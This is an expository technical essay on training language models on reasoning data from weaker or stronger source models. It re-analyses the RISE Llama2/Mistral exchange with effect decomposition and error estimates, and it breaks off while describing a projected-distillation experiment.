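# Training a Stronger Model on a Weaker Model's Reasoning Data, and the Reverse

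## Which model writes the data and which model learns

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text and then on narrower material, which for mathematics, logic and programming often consists of worked solutions written by language models. The model that writes the solutions is the source model, which most papers call the "teacher", and the model that trains on them is the student. One model can be both. When two models are available, developers usually take the solutions from the stronger one, but *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this practice. In its experiment, known as RISE, a stronger model learned more from a weaker model's attempts than from its own, and the weaker model learned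 less from the stronger model's attempts.

### How a student learns from sampled solutions

The common recipe, as Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, set it out, starts from a list of problems with known final answers. The source model writes several solutions to each problem, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the solutions differ. A verifier, which here is only a comparison with the answer key, throws out every solution whose final answer is wrong. The student then trains on the rest by supervised fine-tuning. This adjusts the student's parameters θ, the numbers inside the network, to maximise

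J(θ) = average of log p_θ(r, a | q)

over the surviving sets of problem q, reasoning r and final answer a. Each training step makes the student slightly more likely to write the recorded solution, token by token.

That objective doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still passes the verifier. Bansal and colleagues read 50 solutions from each of two source models and found such false positives 7% more common in the smaller model's solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. The student also picks up habits that nobody selected for. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students' reasoning was about as long as that of the source models whose answers they had trained on. Some researchers skip the filtering and keep failed attempts, and some add an improved answer after each one so that the student trains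 on both the mistake and its correction.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student itself writes several attempts at each problem and a verifier scores them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the better-scoring attempts and lowers it for the others. Every update needs fresh attempts from the student, so larger students need more computation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a run on a model of only 1.7 billion parameters that used 32 processors for at least a week.

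Distillation means training a student on another model's output, usually a larger or better model's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution, the source model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each step, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, counts data as on-policy if the student produced it in its current state, and as off-policy otherwise. Solutions from an earlier version of the student are therefore off-policy, so if a student makes several passes over a fixed file of its own solutions, that data is on-policy only at the start. Off-policy data can contain solutions that the student would rarely produce unaided, while on-policy data trains the student on the situations its own attempts lead to.

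### Three meanings of "weak"

A model can be weaker than another because it has fewer parameters, because it scores lower now, or because it would score lower after both models received the same training. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses weak source models that are smaller, less accurate, or both.

Two of their models show how the meanings of "weaker" can conflict. A model with 7 billion parameters (7B) solved 77.8% of a MATH test set after reinforcement learning. A 14B model from the same family solved 62.2% without reinforcement learning and 80.6% with it. The 7B model is therefore weaker by size, but on the test it is 15.6 points stronger than the 14B model without reinforcement learning and 2.8 points weaker than the 14B model with it. If the 14B model without reinforcement learning improves by imitating the 7B model's solutions,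 it has learned from a smaller model, but also from one that was much better at the task, which is ordinary distillation.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, deliberately chose smaller source models that scored above the student's starting point but below the level the student would reach through its own reinforcement learning. Their 8B student started with an average score of 5.04 on four logic and puzzle tasks, against 44.65 for the 4B source models. In Feng and colleagues' work, one 1.5B source model scored 51.3 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, below the 7B student's 56.7. Another 1.5B source model scored 72.5 when the same student scored 56.3, and they do not present that pair as a strict weak-to-strong test.

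Accuracy after equal training is probably the closest of the three to what people mean by a more capable model. It also takes the most work to establish, because it requires training both models. In RISE, both models have 7 billion parameters, so "weak" can only refer to accuracy.

### The two-by-two table

W is the weaker model and S the stronger, in whichever sense applies. A(student, source) is the student's test accuracy after training on the source model's data. Either model can be the student or the source, so there are four results: A(W, W), A(W, S), A(S, W) and A(S, S).

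| | Data from W | Data from S |
|---|---|---|
| **Student W** | A(W, W) | A(W, S) |
| **Student S** | A(S, W) | A(S, S) |

A(W, W) and A(S, S) are the cases where a model trains on its own output. The table does not include A₀(W) and A₀(S), the accuracies of the two models before this round of training.

The cells are comparable only if the experimenter holds the rest of the procedure equal, which requires deciding what "equal" means. Bansal and colleagues hold compute equal. Because larger models use more compute per solution, their 9B source model writes three solutions for every one from the 27B model. Developers can use the result to decide how to spend a compute budget, but not to judge which model writes the better solution. Filtering also complicates the comparison, because a weaker source model fails more often and so leaves a smaller and easier set of problems. *When the Strongest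 Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing nine source models on one common set of questions and keeping only correct answers.

### Three comparisons and what each can prove

Suppose that S has trained on W's data and reached A(S, W). Papers set this number against three different baselines.

**The untrained student.** If A(S, W) is greater than A₀(S), the training helped, but this doesn't show whether W's data was better than other data. The student may have learned to put its answer in the required format, or the training may have brought out an ability the student already had (elicitation). In either case, almost any worked solutions might have helped as much. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) shows why a control is needed, although it covers feedback at test time and involves no training. Models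 had up to ten attempts at each problem, including the first. On olympiad-level mathematics, accuracy rose by 36.9 points when each model had feedback from the best available adviser, and by 20.7 points when the models tried again without feedback.

**The student trained on its own data.** The difference A(S, W) − A(S, S) holds the student fixed and changes only the source of the data. If the rest of the procedure was the same, a positive difference shows that W's data was better than S's own data for training S. Only this one of the three comparisons directly tests the choice of source, but it is easy to leave out. Yuan and colleagues do not include it in their main results, where they compare the student with its untrained self, with the source model, and with a version of itself trained by reinforcement learning, which changes the training method as well as the data.

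When a student scores above the weaker model that supervised it, so that A(S, W) is greater than A₀(W), this is called weak-to-strong generalization. It shows that the source model's accuracy was not a ceiling, but not that the student improved, because the student may have started higher. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a 7B student solved 60.2% of the MATH test problems before training. It solved 52.0% after training on all the solutions, right and wrong, of a 0.5B source model that solved 32.2%. The student finished nearly 20 points above its source but about 8 points below its own starting score. Yuan and colleagues also report Reasoning Gap Recovered, which is the student's lead over the source model divided by the lead it would have after reinforcement learning. Here it is 41%, which looks like partial success even though the student got worse.

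### Source effect, student effect and interaction

Write D(s) = A(s, W) − A(s, S) for the advantage, to student s, of W's data over S's data. Three quantities then summarise the table:

- source effect = [D(W) + D(S)] / 2
- student effect = [A(S, W) + A(S, S) − A(W, W) − A(W, S)] / 2
- interaction = D(S) − D(W)

The source effect is the average advantage of W's data. The student effect is the average lead of student S, whatever it trains on. The interaction is how much more W's data helps S than it helps W. Since D(S) = source effect + interaction/2 and D(W) = source effect − interaction/2, a result for one student always combines the source effect with the interaction. Training only S can show that W's data is better for S, but not whether it suits S in particular or would be better for any student. If D(W) and D(S) are both positive, W's data is better for both students, and fit isn't needed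 to explain why it ranks higher.

The same arithmetic applies when the two students and two source models are four different models. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained five students on mathematics solutions from each of eleven source models and averaged every result over three runs. Here are the results for two of the students and two of the source models. DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger source, scoring 91.1 on the same tests, compared with 82.5 for Qwen-3-8B.

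| | Data from Qwen-3-8B | Data from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Student Qwen-2.5-3B** | 34.2 | 29.6 |
| **Student Qwen-3-14B** | 74.6 | 77.1 |

When Qwen-3-8B takes the place of W, the small student scores 4.6 points higher with Qwen-3-8B's data than with the other source's, while the large student scores 2.5 points lower, so neither source is better for both. The source effect, averaged over the two students, is about +1 point, and the interaction (the large student's difference minus the small student's) is −7.1 points.

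Other pairs in the same experiment show a different pattern. All five students did better on data from QwQ-32B than on data from GPT-OSS-120B, by between 10.1 and 13.3 points. The gap depended almost entirely on the source model, and it favoured QwQ-32B even though that model's own score was slightly lower (85.2 against 88.3). A source model's accuracy therefore predicts the value of its data poorly. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the most accurate source model (27.0) produced the worst student (19.7), while the best student (22.8) was trained on answers to the same prompts from a source model in the middle of the ranking.

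Interactions are harder to interpret when the students' scores are far apart, because a five-point difference may not mean the same thing at 30% as at 77%. If the same source is better for both students, the interaction can shrink or vanish when the scores are converted to another scale. A reversal like the one in the table, where each student scores higher with a different source, remains on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

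One more comparison turns up in this literature, and Qu and colleagues report it alongside the useful one: the strong student did better on the weak model's data than the weak student did. In symbols,

A(S, W) − A(W, W) = student effect + interaction/2.

The source effect cancels out. If training on W's data gave every student ten points less, both terms on the left would fall by ten and their difference would not change. The interaction remains on the right, but a single column of the table is not enough to separate it from the student effect, which is usually far larger. In the example above, the student effect is 44 points, and the 14B student beats the 3B student by more than 40 on either source's data. Cupiał and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they paired thirteen models with one another for feedback. Which model received the feedback accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation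 in gains, and which model gave it accounted for 1% to 12%. We should expect a stronger student to finish ahead of a weaker one on the same data, whatever the data was like.

The claim to be tested is that a stronger model learns more from a weaker model's attempts than from its own, A(S, W) > A(S, S), and that the weaker model learns less from the stronger model's attempts than from its own, A(W, S) < A(W, W).

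## The RISE experiment, in which two models exchanged their mistakes

Both halves of this claim rest on one small table in an appendix to the RISE paper, which Qu and colleagues released in July 2024. Most of the paper is about how to train a model to improve its own answer over several attempts. The exchange of data between two models was a side experiment, although the project's website lists it among the four main questions of the work.

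The weaker model is Meta's Llama2-7B and the stronger is Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, both from 2023. The exchange used only GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Before training, Llama2 solved 10.5% of the test problems at the first attempt and Mistral solved 33.7%, so the RISE result describes models that got most of these problems wrong. Models of this size have since become far better. On the harder MATH problems, Mistral solved 7.5%, about a tenth of what Yuan and colleagues' 7B model solved after reinforcement learning.

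### How RISE builds its training data

RISE trains a model to answer a problem given the problem and the model's own earlier attempts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gives it only the problem. Each attempt is followed by a fixed message that the answer is incorrect and a request to try again. Qu and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The state is all the text so far, an action is one complete solution, and the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

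In the first round of data collection, each training problem goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a solution, and the verifier checks it.
2. If the answer is right, the rollout ends there and contains only that solution.
3. If the answer is wrong, GPT-3.5, a stronger commercial model from OpenAI, reads the conversation so far and writes five new solutions.
4. The verifier picks a correct one of the five, if there is one, and this becomes the next turn of the rollout.

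The correction can therefore be wrong too, when GPT-3.5 fails five times. In a second round the model may make two attempts before GPT-3.5 takes over. The exchange used only first-round data, so each rollout holds at most one failed attempt by the source model. (The pseudocode numbers its rounds differently from the text. Read literally, it would leave the first round without any attempt by the model at all.)

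One printed example, from a model after two rounds of training, shows what the method is meant to teach. A ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first twenty minutes and 25% more in the next twenty. In its first attempt, the model adds 4 points instead of 25% and gets a total of 12. After the retry message, it calculates that 25% of 4 is 1 and gets the correct total of 9.

The 7B models often ignored the instructions for revising an answer, so Qu and colleagues added an earlier stage, which they call "knowledge boosting". Before collecting a model's own attempts, they fine-tuned it on complete multi-turn rollouts from a more capable model (GPT-3.5, according to a later remark in the paper). The boosted model then wrote the attempts. For the main training run, they went back to the original model and trained it on the data from all rounds so far, because this worked better than continuing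 from the latest version. The Llama2 that learned from "its own" attempts was therefore not the same Llama2 that had written them, so the data was off-policy from the start by the definition given earlier.

### Whether the student imitates the failed attempts

A reader might assume that a method for learning from mistakes never trains the student to make them. The paper is ambiguous on this point. The student maximises

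J(θ) = average over problems of Σₜ log p_θ(ỹₜ | sₜ) · exp(rₜ / τ)

where sₜ is the text before turn t, ỹₜ is the solution at that turn, rₜ is its reward, and τ is a constant that sets how much more a right answer counts than a wrong one. This is the objective from the previous section with a weight on each solution. In the accompanying definitions ỹₜ is the improved solution. On that reading the failed attempts appear only inside sₜ, where the student reads them but does not learn to write them.

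Algorithm 1, the pseudocode for data collection, instead saves every turn of the rollout with its reward, including the model's own failed attempts, and only the last turn comes from GPT-3.5. If the loss then runs over all the saved turns, the student does imitate the failures, but with a smaller weight. The paper's text mostly agrees with the pseudocode. Qu and colleagues write that the objective learns from "both high- and low-quality parts" of a rollout, and they found that training on all the data beat training on only the successful rollouts or only the successful responses.

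The plain formula favoured easy problems, so the researchers also "center the exponentiated rewards" around the average for all attempts at the same problem. This could mean subtracting the average after taking the exponential, or before it, as in the earlier method they compare theirs to. The list of training settings doesn't include τ, but the weights are easy to work out for τ = 1.

| | Failed attempt | Its correction | Problem solved at first attempt |
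|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain formula** | 1.00 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| **Average subtracted after the exponential** | −0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| **Average subtracted before the exponential** | 0.61 | 1.65 | 1.00 |

A negative weight makes the student less likely to repeat a failed attempt, and a positive weight makes it more likely to. On two of the three versions, a student that trains on another model's rollouts therefore also learns to make some of that model's mistakes, while on the third it learns to avoid them. The scores from the exchange can't show which of these two mechanisms for "learning from mistakes" was at work.

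### The scores

In the exchange, each model trained once on the file of rollouts built around its own attempts and once on the file built around the other's. Qu and colleagues report four scores for each resulting model, all in percent:

- **First attempt:** one solution to each problem.
- **Parallel vote:** five separate first attempts, with the most common answer counting as the model's answer.
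- **Five-turn vote:** five successive attempts, again with a majority vote over the answers. The retry message says that the previous answer was wrong even when it was right, so the model gets no real information from it. After one round of training, the model sees only its most recent attempt.
- **Five turns with verifier:** the model stops as soon as an answer is right, so a problem counts as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds.

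| | First attempt | Parallel vote | Five-turn vote | Five turns with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama2, untrained** | 10.5 | 22.8 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| **Llama2, own data** | 35.6 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 63.9 |
| **Llama2, Mistral's data** | 27.1 | 40.1 | 45.2 | 59.1 |
| **Mistral, untrained** | 33.7 | 49.4 | 39.0 | 46.9 |
| **Mistral, own data** | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 | 68.6 |
| **Mistral, Llama2's data** | 38.2 | 55.4 | 62.7 | 73.5 |

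Both inequalities hold on the five-turn vote, the paper's main measure. Mistral scored 62.7 when trained on Llama2's data and 59.2 when trained on its own, while Llama2 scored 45.2 when trained on Mistral's data and 50.7 when trained on its own. These scores look less like an asymmetry in the two-by-two table, with Llama2 as W and Mistral as S, because both models scored higher with Llama2's data.

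| | Data from Llama2 | Data from Mistral | Advantage of Llama2's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student Llama2** | 50.7 | 45.2 | 5.5 |
| **Student Mistral** | 62.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |

The data containing Llama2's attempts was better for both students. The source effect is (5.5 + 3.5) / 2 = 4.5 points, the student effect is 13.0, and the interaction is 3.5 − 5.5 = −2.0. Mistral therefore gained by switching to Llama2's data, and Llama2 lost by switching away from it. This difference between the datasets is a simpler description of all four results than "The strong model learns more from the weak model's data, but not the reverse", which suggests that data transfers more easily from a weaker model to a stronger one than in the other direction.

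Llama2's data helped Llama2 more than it helped Mistral, the opposite of what we would expect if the stronger student gained a special benefit from the weaker model's data. After adjusting for the overall difference between the two datasets, each model did only about a point better on its own data than on the other's.

The other measures give the same ranking of the files but different interactions.

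| | Advantage to Llama2 | Advantage to Mistral | Source effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First attempt** | 8.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 | −5.6 |
| **Parallel vote** | 9.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 | −4.8 |
| **Five-turn vote** | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −2.0 |
| **Five turns with verifier** | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

The interaction disappears with the verifier. Qu and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result without separating them. Llama2's mistakes may be "more informative", which would be a source effect, and Mistral's mistakes may be harder for a worse model to comprehend, which would be an interaction. The numbers are mostly evidence of a source effect.

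### How much could be chance

If a model solves a share p of n test problems, the standard error of its score, the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) works this out for a programming test with 164 problems, where a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. GSM8K has eight times as many test problems, and each score in the exchange has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Treating the two scores in a comparison as independent, the squares of their standard errors add up, which gives these results for the five-turn vote:

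| | Estimate | Standard error | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advantage of Llama2's data to Llama2** | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 to 9.3 |
| **Advantage of Llama2's data to Mistral** | 3.5 | 1.9 | −0.2 to 7.2 |
| **Source effect** | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 to 7.2 |
| **Interaction** | −2.0 | 2.7 | −7.3 to 3.3 |

The source effect is more than three standard errors from zero. The most commonly quoted result, that the stronger model did better on the weaker model's data than on its own, is just under two standard errors from zero. The interaction could easily be zero, or a few points in either direction. On first attempts, the interaction is about two standard errors from zero, with Llama2 losing more from the other model's data. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the two students responded differently.

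This calculation probably overstates the error that comes from the choice of test problems. All the models were tested on the same problems, and two versions of Mistral will tend to fail on the same hard ones, so part of the chance variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing differences problem by problem for this reason. Qu and colleagues report only totals, so the size of the correction is unknown. If right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.5 between the two Mistral runs, the standard error of the 3.5-point difference would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3, and the difference would be clearly larger than chance in the choice of problems could explain.

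It also leaves out the error from randomness in training, which more test problems would not reduce. A second run would sample different attempts and corrections and process them in a different order, so the resulting model would score somewhat differently. In the checklist that accompanies the published paper, Qu and colleagues write that they could not afford to run their experiments more than once and intended to use three random seeds for the final version. The published table has no error bars, and its numbers are the same as in July. Suppose, for illustration, that scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of each difference would then be about 2.9 instead of 1.9. Neither student's advantage from training on Llama2's data would reach two standard errors by itself, though the source effect narrowly would.

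Another experiment in the paper suggests how sensitive these scores are to small changes in the data. Qu and colleagues added one turn to each of Llama2's own successful rollouts. When the added turn repeated the correct solution word for word, Llama2's five-turn vote fell from 50.7 to 46.2. When it gave a different correct solution, the score was 51.1. The 4.5-point drop from the duplicated turn is as large as the whole source effect in the exchange.

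### Better first answers or better revisions

RISE is supposed to teach revision, and Llama2 gained more between the first attempt and the five-turn vote when it trained on Mistral's data (18.1 points) than when it trained on its own (15.1). It still ended up with a lower score with Mistral's data because its first attempts were 8.5 points worse. Some of the larger gain reflects the lower start, since a model that fails more often has more to correct. As a share of the problems Llama2 got wrong at first, the net gain was practically the same, at 25% with Mistral's data and 23% with its own.

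Revision has a stricter test, which the paper also uses. A model that makes five attempts and takes a vote will improve even if it never learns anything from its earlier attempts, so the five-turn vote should beat the parallel vote, which uses the same number of solutions. Neither model passed this test before training. Afterwards the margins were as follows:

| | On Llama2's data | On Mistral's data |
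|---|---|---|
| **Student Llama2** | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| **Student Mistral** | 7.3 | 8.6 |

Here Mistral's data did better for both students, by 4.1 and 1.3 points. The standard errors are about 2.7, so the differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that Llama2's mistakes were better for learning to correct mistakes. Students trained on Llama2's data were better at solving the problem on the first attempt, and their lead was large enough that they were still ahead after five rounds of revision.

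Qu and colleagues also note that training on the exchanged data did not harm first attempts. That is true compared with the untrained Llama2, whose first-attempt score rose from 10.5 to 27.1. But the boosted Llama2 had already reached 32.9 before this training.

### Who wrote the corrections

Calling the two files "Llama2's data" and "Mistral's data" is a little misleading, because each contains a lot of GPT-3.5's text. Whenever the source model failed, GPT-3.5 wrote the solution that the student most needed to learn from. GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% of the test problems at the first attempt, about twice Mistral's score. The exchange therefore compares two sets of attempts that a third, much stronger model had corrected. It does not show what happens when a strong model learns from a weak one without a stronger model's corrections.

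In one variant, Mistral corrected itself. For each failed attempt it wrote 16 new solutions, and the verifier chose the best. After one round of training on this data, Mistral's five-turn vote was 39.5, compared with 39.0 before training and 59.2 with GPT-3.5's corrections. Its parallel vote fell from 49.4 to 44.4. The paper's introduction reports a 6.6-point improvement over five turns for this variant, but the first-attempt score in the paper's table is 36.8, which makes the improvement 2.7. So nearly all of the 20 points that Mistral gained from "its own" data depended on GPT-3.5 writing the corrections.

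Self-correction did help Llama-3-8B, a later model from Meta, which went from 52.5 to 73.8 on the five-turn vote with the same method and no outside help. Qu and colleagues think Mistral would have needed more rounds, which they didn't have the computing resources to run. Nobody exchanged self-corrected data between the two models, though that would have been a cleaner test of whether a weaker model's reasoning can teach a stronger one.

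Seeing a failed attempt before the correction helped Llama2. When it trained only on the stronger model's correct solutions, without the attempts that came before them, its five-turn vote scored 34.0 instead of 50.7. This comparison doesn't show whether it matters which model made the failed attempts.

### Whether Llama2 was the weaker source

Llama2's attempts appear to come from its boosted version. The general description of the method says that data collection starts from a boosted model, and the main results show a boosted stage for Llama2 and none for Mistral. If so, these were the two models that wrote the attempts:

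| | First attempt | Parallel vote | Five-turn vote | Five turns with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama2, boosted** | 32.9 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 55.5 |
| **Mistral, untrained** | 33.7 | 49.4 | 39.0 | 46.9 |

Mistral and Llama2 are nearly level on first attempts, where Mistral leads by 0.8 points, less than half a standard error. Mistral leads by 4.0 points on the parallel vote, and Llama2 leads by 8.6 when it can retry with a verifier. Llama2 is still the weaker model when both are trained equally, scoring 12 to 14 points lower than Mistral on the same data. But by present accuracy it was hardly a weaker source, so it would be wrong to say that a strong model learned from one that could solve only a tenth of the problems.

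Boosting also made the two files differ in ways unrelated to strength. The boosted Llama2 had learned to write like GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 then wrote the corrections, so the attempts and corrections in Llama2's file may have followed each other more naturally than those in Mistral's. Llama2's file may also have contained the boosting data. Algorithm 1 begins each round's data with everything from the round before, so if boosting counts as an earlier round, Llama2's file included multi-turn rollouts by GPT-3.5 that Mistral's file lacked. Those rollouts would help both students, which matches the results.

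Llama2's score on first attempts after training on Mistral's data fits this suspicion. It was 27.1, well below the boosted model's 32.9 and very close to the 27.4 that Llama2 reached from the stronger model's correct solutions alone. It looks like the score of a Llama2 that was never boosted. Llama2 needed boosting because it had trouble with the format and instructions, while Mistral seems to have managed without it, so a file without boosting data would have hurt Llama2 more. This could also explain the interaction on first attempts. None of this is certain, because the description of the exchange does not specify exactly what went into each file.

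If the untrained Llama2 wrote the attempts instead, it was the weaker source, but its file may also have had more corrections from GPT-3.5. The model wrote one rollout per training problem, and Qu and colleagues don't report how many of these contained a failure. If each model failed as often on the training problems as on the test, the untrained Llama2 would have failed about 6,700 times and Mistral about 5,000 times. Llama2's file would then have had about a third more corrections, and both students might have done better with it for that reason alone. For the boosted Llama2, the same estimate gives almost as many failures as Mistral's, though boosting probably included some of the same training problems and may have made its failures rarer.

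A better-controlled version of the exchange would use only problems both models had failed, give both files the same number of rollouts, and boost both source models or neither. The version of Llama2 that wrote the attempts would then matter much less.

### The remark about GPT-3.5

The second half of Qu and colleagues' claim is that data from a stronger model does not help a weaker one. In support, they add that using GPT-3.5's rollouts in the boosting stage "does not improve performance for any model" in their main results. Those results contain only one boosted model, Llama2, and boosting improved it more than anything else did. On GSM8K, its first-attempt score rose from 10.5 to 32.9 and its five-turn vote from 11.1 to 39.2. On MATH, its five-turn vote rose from 1.4 to 5.5. One round of the full RISE procedure raised the GSM8K vote to 50.7, so boosting alone produced 28 points of the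 40-point improvement.

The remark may refer only to the ability to revise. The boosted Llama2 still did worse with five successive attempts (39.2) than with five parallel ones (45.4), so imitating GPT-3.5 had not taught it to use its earlier answers well. This narrower claim is reasonable and agrees with the paper's separate finding that corrections to a model's own attempts worked better than expert data alone. But these scores contradict the much broader claim that a weaker model can't learn from a stronger one's output.

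The evidence for the downward half of the asymmetry is therefore a single run, in which Llama2 trained on Mistral's rollouts. Even that run raised Llama2's five-turn score from 11.1 to 45.2. Qu and colleagues tested one pair of models, in one round of training, on one set of school arithmetic problems. With only two source models, we cannot separate the effect of a source's strength from the effects of other differences between Llama2 and Mistral.

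## Whether data works best when it resembles the student's own

The first explanation for Llama2's poor results on Mistral's data is that a student learns best from the situations its own attempts will put it in. Qu and colleagues designed RISE around this idea. They wanted the training data to show mistakes the student was likely to make, and argued that another model's mistakes would be irrelevant to it. The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions.

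### Why copied behaviour goes wrong

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied learners that make T decisions in a row, such as steering a car in a racing game. The usual method records an expert at work and trains the learner to make the same decision in each recorded situation. Suppose the learner still disagrees with the expert in a share ε of those situations. When it acts alone, one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no training to rely on. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, the total cost J has the limit

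J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The chance that the learner makes a mistake at some point is at most Tε, and after that it may get up to T decisions wrong, so the expected number of wrong decisions is at most T²ε.

For example, a learner might have to repeat a yes-or-no value many times, reading the previous answer at each step and copying it wrongly with a probability of 1%. If someone always supplies the correct previous answer, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 in 10 steps and 1 in 100 steps. If the learner reads its own previous answer instead, an error persists until a second error cancels it. The expected number of mistakes is then about 0.5 in 10 steps and 29 in 100, according to a formula that Ross and colleagues cite, so a sequence ten times as long has about 55 times as many mistakes.

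Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has three steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.
3. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the process returns to step 2.

If ε is now the rate of disagreement in the learner's own situations, the limit becomes J(expert) + uTε, where u is the most a single wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but when mistakes are irreparable, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The two limits also use different values of ε, and this one may be higher because the situations the learner gets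 itself into may be harder for it than the expert's.

DAgger trains a learner on situations the learner itself reaches, paired with the expert's decisions about what to do in them. It is therefore a reason to train a student on its own failed attempts with someone else's corrections, but not a reason to prefer the student's own solutions.

In RISE, a situation is the problem together with the earlier attempts, and a decision is a complete new solution. A student trained on another model's failures learns to respond to those failures, but at test time it has to respond to its own. Each failed revision then becomes part of the next situation. RISE allows only five attempts, so T² is at most five times T. The argument is stronger within a single solution, where on-policy distillation applies it, because each token is a decision and T can run to hundreds or thousands.

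### Expert data against the student's own attempts

To test the idea, Qu and colleagues compared three sources of data for one round of RISE on GSM8K: an expert model, the student's own attempts, and the best of 16 samples from the student. Improving on the student's own attempts worked better than using expert data alone. Students that imitated the expert reduced their training loss, but the improvement did not carry over to new problems. Qu and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models tend to memorise unfamiliar examples.

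The comparison changes more than whose mistakes the student sees, though. The researchers also attribute the weakness of expert rollouts to commercial models being bad at improving their own wrong answers. GPT-3.5 scored 71.0% with a vote over five successive attempts, compared with 80.6% with a vote over five independent ones. A student that imitates such rollouts sees poor revisions as well as another model's mistakes. In the exchange between Llama2 and Mistral, GPT-3.5 wrote the corrections in both files, so that experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of whose mistakes the student sees.

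### Artificial mistakes

A program can easily generate mistakes followed by corrections. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on such data teaches students to correct their own mistakes. It used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks in which a program could check every step: multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

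They trained two versions of each model. One was trained only on correct solutions. The other was trained on data in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four artificial errors. For each error, a program replaced a correct step with a wrong one, added the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake", and then gave the correct step. The model learned to write the admission and the correction, but the training loss excluded the wrong step so that the model would not learn to make it.

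The artificial errors were realistic. Wu and colleagues looked at the errors that models made after training on correct solutions, then wrote rules to imitate them, such as forgetting to carry a digit. For multiplication, they compared 10,000 samples generated with these rules to 100 real errors from each model. At least 95% of the real errors appeared, token for token, among the samples.

Training on them still did little for accuracy. On multiplication, all three models gained less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two models gained roughly 10 points and Google's Gemma gained nothing. To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and had the trained model continue. Some of these errors came from the program, and others from the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

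| | Artificial errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, Sudoku: noticed the error** | 94% | 8% |
| **Gemma, multiplication: noticed the error** | 83% | 20% |
| **Qwen, multiplication: noticed the error** | 100% | 78% |
| **Qwen, multiplication: corrected the error** | 99% | 40% |

In a quarter of the cases where Qwen failed to correct a real multiplication error, it simply repeated the original mistake.

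Wu and colleagues concluded that the failure on multiplication came from a mismatch between the program's errors, which are plausible but randomly placed, and a model's errors, which depend on the context in which it goes wrong. They had also considered whether checking a step might be as hard as doing it, but the problem persisted in Sudoku, where moves are much easier to check than to find.

This is good evidence that the right mixture of errors is not enough. But part of the drop may have a simpler cause. An artificial error is usually in a step that the model can do correctly, so the model can detect it by comparing the recorded answer with its own. A real error is in a step that a closely related model got wrong, and the student will often get it wrong again. Training on its own errors might not fix that. Wu and colleagues did not train a version on the models' own errors, so the experiment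 doesn't show that this would have worked. It also doesn't show how well errors from another model would have worked, which, unlike the program's, occur in a real attempt to solve the problem.

### Corrections that stay close to the attempt

RISE replaces a failed attempt with a completely new solution, whereas *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model to make the smallest edit that corrects the attempt. The student trains only on problems that it failed in all 16 attempts. Training raises the probability of the inserted tokens relative to the deleted ones, and the student also trains on any correct solutions it finds itself. In the next round, the student makes new attempts and receives new corrections.

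Their analysis extends the DAgger argument. Let H be the maximum number of tokens in a solution, m the number of tokens the correction changes, and η a measure of how much one changed token can affect the quality of the student's later decisions. The student's shortfall from the best possible performance is then at most

H × (cost of imperfect learning) + ηmH

If the edit stays small as solutions get longer, the second term grows in proportion to H. If the correction replaces the whole solution, m is about as large as H, and the term grows in proportion to H². For a solution of 1,000 tokens, the second term is 50 times larger for a complete rewrite than for an edit of 20 tokens. These terms only give an upper limit, so actual performance may not follow the same pattern.

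To test the effect of edit size, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B on different corrections of its failed GSM8K attempts. In a separate test, a copy of the student without this training wrote the corrections, given the right answers. The researchers used the held-out problems to measure how much the student forgot.

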